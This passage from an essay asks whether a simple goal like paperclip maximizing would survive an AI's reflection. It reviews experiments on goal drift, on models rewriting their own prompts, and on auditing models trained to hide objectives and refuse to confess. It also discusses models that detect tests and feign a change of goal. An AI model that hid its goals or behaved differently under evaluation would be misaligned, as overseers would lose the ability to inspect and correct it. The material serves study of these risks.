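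But these models come from three different companies and differ in much more than size. The malicious character's description also told it to give plausible information that misleads people, so it had learned to get answers wrong. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, it scored about 11 points below the loving version for all three models. WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, leaves less room for deceit, and the gap there was 2.8 points for every model. Each WinoGrande score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so even that gap may be partly chance. Malice is also a poor substitute for an interest in paperclips, because it gives a model a reason to answer badly.

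In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) kept the model the same and changed only a short statement of values in its instructions. They had Claude Opus 5 repeatedly improve programs for six tasks, such as packing circles into a square and playing a hard version of Tetris. They based the statements on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values. One was written to promote openness to change and included an instruction to prefer bold transformations, while its opposite was written to promote conservation. They ran each statement ten times on every task, with 15 sessions per run.

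The statements made a difference. After adjusting for differences between tasks, a randomly chosen openness run beat a randomly chosen conservation run about 79 percent of the time. On a programming contest problem, every openness run beat every conservation run. A meaningless text of similar length had no detectable effect overall.

An objector can cite this as evidence that values affect how well a system performs. However, these values are mostly advice about how to work, and a paperclip maximizer would have good reason to adopt a bold style if it led to more paperclips. Another comparison, which uses Schwartz's theory, is closer to the objection. It compares self-transcendence, which covers concern for other people and nature, with self-enhancement, which covers achievement and power. Runs with self-transcendence did slightly worse than runs with no values, and they lost to self-enhancement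 about 62 percent of the time. Someone who thinks nobler values make a mind more capable would expect the opposite, but the effects were small and varied a lot between tasks.

### Letting a system revise its goal

To test whether reflection changes a simple goal, researchers would train systems to pursue paperclips even when nobody mentions them. They would give each system a library of moral philosophy, time to examine its goal, and a way to change it, perhaps by writing new examples for its own further training. Then they would put the system in charge of an unfamiliar simulated town and see what it produced. They would repeat the test with increasingly capable systems and record how often the systems kept the goal.

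The survival rate would mean little without comparisons. Goals might fade over time for reasons that have nothing to do with reflection, so some systems should spend the same period on unrelated work. Others should start with a humane goal. Suppose, with invented figures, that the paperclip goal survived in 90, 70 and 40 percent of systems at three rising levels of ability, while the humane goal survived in 90 percent at every level. That would be good evidence for the objector. If both rates fell together, reflection would be weakening goals without favoring better ones. If more capable systems kept the paperclip goal more often, that would fit the argument for goal preservation.

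The researchers should also record which goals replace making paperclips. Moral realists who expect a superintelligence to discover the moral truth should expect the new goals to become more alike as the systems become more capable. If some systems came to pursue stamps and others high scores, it would be hard to believe they were all discovering the same truth.

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six language models rewrite their own system prompts, the instructions a model reads before each conversation. Every run started with an empty prompt. The model drafted a new version, tried it in conversations, and then either adopted it and continued or said it was finished. Over 54 runs, all six models usually wrote that they valued honesty, clarity and curiosity, and these values already appeared in the first version. None wrote that it valued deception or power.

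Nobody had given the models an odd goal to reject, so this result is weaker support than it looks for the view that reflection leads to decent values. Stroganov also asked five of the models about their values without having them rewrite their prompts. Each model's final prompts were closer to its own original answers than to any other model's, which suggests that the values came from its earlier training. It is also unsafe to judge a model by what it writes about itself. In one run, GPT-4o rewrote its prompt about a hundred times and described the changes as great advances. When Stroganov sampled 20 of these changes, a judge could not reliably prefer the new version's answers to the old version's for any of them.

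Liang and colleagues also let their agent revise its values on the programming contest problem. The performance differences between the groups shrank to about a third of their earlier size, as openness runs got worse and conservation runs got better. Most of the revised statements had become specific to the task, and they tended to grow to several times their original length, so they were probably closer to working notes than to conclusions about what is worth wanting. The result is therefore probably weak evidence that different minds move toward the same values, though an objector might read it that way.

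### Keeping an assigned goal

More researchers have studied whether models keep a goal they are given. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put models in charge of a simulated investment fund and told them either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies they invested in. The researchers then used news stories and emails from colleagues to pressure the models toward the other goal, but never ordered them to switch. They scored each model's drift from its assigned goal on a scale of 0 to 1 by comparing its purchases with those it made without this pressure.

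All four models drifted from their goals. When the instructions simply stated the goal, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for models told to maximize profits and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to minimize emissions. The models gave up profits for the environment more readily than the reverse. That is roughly what an objector would hope to see, although the messages on one side may just have been more persuasive. But the models drifted much less when the instructions called profit, or low emissions, their "one and only goal". With that wording, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stuck to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write.

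Newer models stick to their goals better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar simulation, run for 30 rounds with the firmer instructions, in which only the oldest model, GPT-4o-mini, drifted noticeably. But when newer models took over a fund that GPT-4o-mini had steered away from its goal, several continued in the same wrong direction. Models could also keep a goal out of habit. When the researchers changed the instruction from maximizing profits to minimizing emissions, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profits. A version of Claude that reasons at length before acting usually switched.

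In these cases the models seem to have continued a pattern in the record they were given, without judging whether the goal was good. The assigned goal may not have been a final goal either. If a model maximizes profits because its instructions say so, and stops when they change, its final goal may be to follow instructions rather than to make profits. The results are therefore better evidence about whether a system can act steadily on a narrow goal than about whether it would keep one after reflection. A second simulation by Menon and colleagues would test reflection better, because most people would agree about which of its two competing goals is better. In it, a model running an emergency room is instructed to put insured patients first but is under pressure to treat the sickest first.

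### Looking inside

Asking a system what it wants is a poor way to find out. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would not advance that goal by telling us. A paperclip maximizer would have the same reason not to reveal its goal. Even an honest system might not know what goal its training had given it.

Researchers could give investigators a set of models, some with one implanted goal, some with several and some with none, without revealing which are which. The investigators would study each model's internal activity to identify its goals, if any, and then test their answer by changing that activity. For example, if they thought they had found where a model represents paperclips as its goal, they could replace that activity with the activity for stamps and check whether the model started planning for stamps. Methods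 that passed could then be used on models trained in the ordinary way, which would give direct evidence about how likely such training is to produce a single simple goal.

Anthropic ran an early version of this exercise in its 2025 study *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The researchers trained a model to do whatever it believed would score well with reward models, the systems that grade answers during training, even where those systems were mistaken. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three teams found the objective by searching the model's training data, questioning the model and examining its internal activity. The fourth team could talk to the model but had no access to its training data or internal activity, and it did not find the objective.

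One success with one model doesn't tell us how reliable such methods are. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator then examined each model and made ten guesses. When it could only chat with the model, at least one guess was right in 35.5 percent of attempts. This rose to 58 percent with the best tool, which had a second AI write many opening passages for the model to continue.

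Tools for looking inside the models were less useful. They helped mainly with models that had learned their behavior from documents about it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. For those models, the average success rate rose from about 40 to 47 percent. For models that had learned from example conversations, the rate hardly changed. The investigator also knew that every model had a hidden behavior. Someone inspecting an ordinary model wouldn't have that knowledge, and would need to find out how often the method detects a simple goal that isn't there, since the likelihood ratio depends on false alarms as well as successes.

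Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, got better results with much smaller goals. They gave a programming model a list of two to four jobs, such as checking a list for palindromes, and looked for where it represented the next job. They found 122 attention heads, components that carry information from one part of the text to another. They copied the output of these heads into a second run of the same model, without the list, and asked it what job was being done. When the output came from three tokens before the first run began the job, the second run's description was at least partly right more than 90 percent of the time. When they copied the same output into an unfinished program in another programming language, it usually triggered the same job there.

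This is the kind of evidence an inspection test needs, because the researchers predicted what the model would do and then changed it. But each job was written in the model's instructions, and Sen Sharma and colleagues think the model keeps rereading it there. A final goal that came from training might not be written in the text, so the same heads might not reveal it. They also found that stopping these 122 heads from reading the instructions did little harm, while stopping 250 did a great deal. A model can evidently represent a goal in more than one place, so failing to find a paperclip goal in one of them would be weak evidence that the model has no such goal.

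### What better experiments could fix

Language models learn from text that contains both moral philosophy and stories about paperclip maximizers. If a model with the goal of making paperclips gave it up after reflection, it might be repeating the philosophy, and if it kept the goal, it might be acting out the stories. Researchers could remove much of this problem by leaving such texts out of the training data, or by choosing goals nobody has written about, such as a particular arrangement of pebbles. They could also train systems entirely in simulated worlds, without any human writing. An objector who thinks reason alone leads to moral truth should accept that test, though such systems might need a great deal of training before they could reason about morality.

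An implanted goal may also be superficial. According to *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), alignment training selects a helpful assistant from the many characters a language model can already imitate. Training a model to love paperclips might likewise select a character who loves paperclips, and another prompt might bring back the original character. Sheshadri and colleagues told the models in their experiments that they were playing a fictional AI called PRISM-4.

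Maiya and colleagues tested how deep their trained characters went by telling the models to drop any role-play and answer as their real selves. On average, the trained characters held up better than characters created with instructions alone. But a model can keep a sarcastic tone without that tone guiding its plans. A stronger test would check whether a system works toward its goal in situations unlike its training, especially when doing so reduces its reward. Anthropic's model came closer to passing this test, because it also did things that it believed the graders liked but that its training had never rewarded.

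A system that recognizes a test might behave differently during it. If a paperclip maximizer suspected that its makers would delete it for caring about paperclips, it would have a reason to pretend that reflection had changed its mind. Researchers can make tests more realistic and look inside the system for signs that it suspects it is being tested. Neither remedy is complete, because more capable systems, whose results matter most, will probably be better at spotting tests.

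No superintelligence exists to test, and no experiment can get around that. A gap that stays at 2 points across three model sizes might widen at a fourth, and a goal that survives reflection in every present system might not survive in one that understands ethics far better than we do. Testing a wider range of sizes would make us less likely to miss a sudden change, but it couldn't rule one out. Objectors who dismiss a steady gap because a superintelligence will be different can't then rely on the good behavior of today's models. The same applies to defenders who dismiss a growing gap but rely on today's models keeping their assigned goals.
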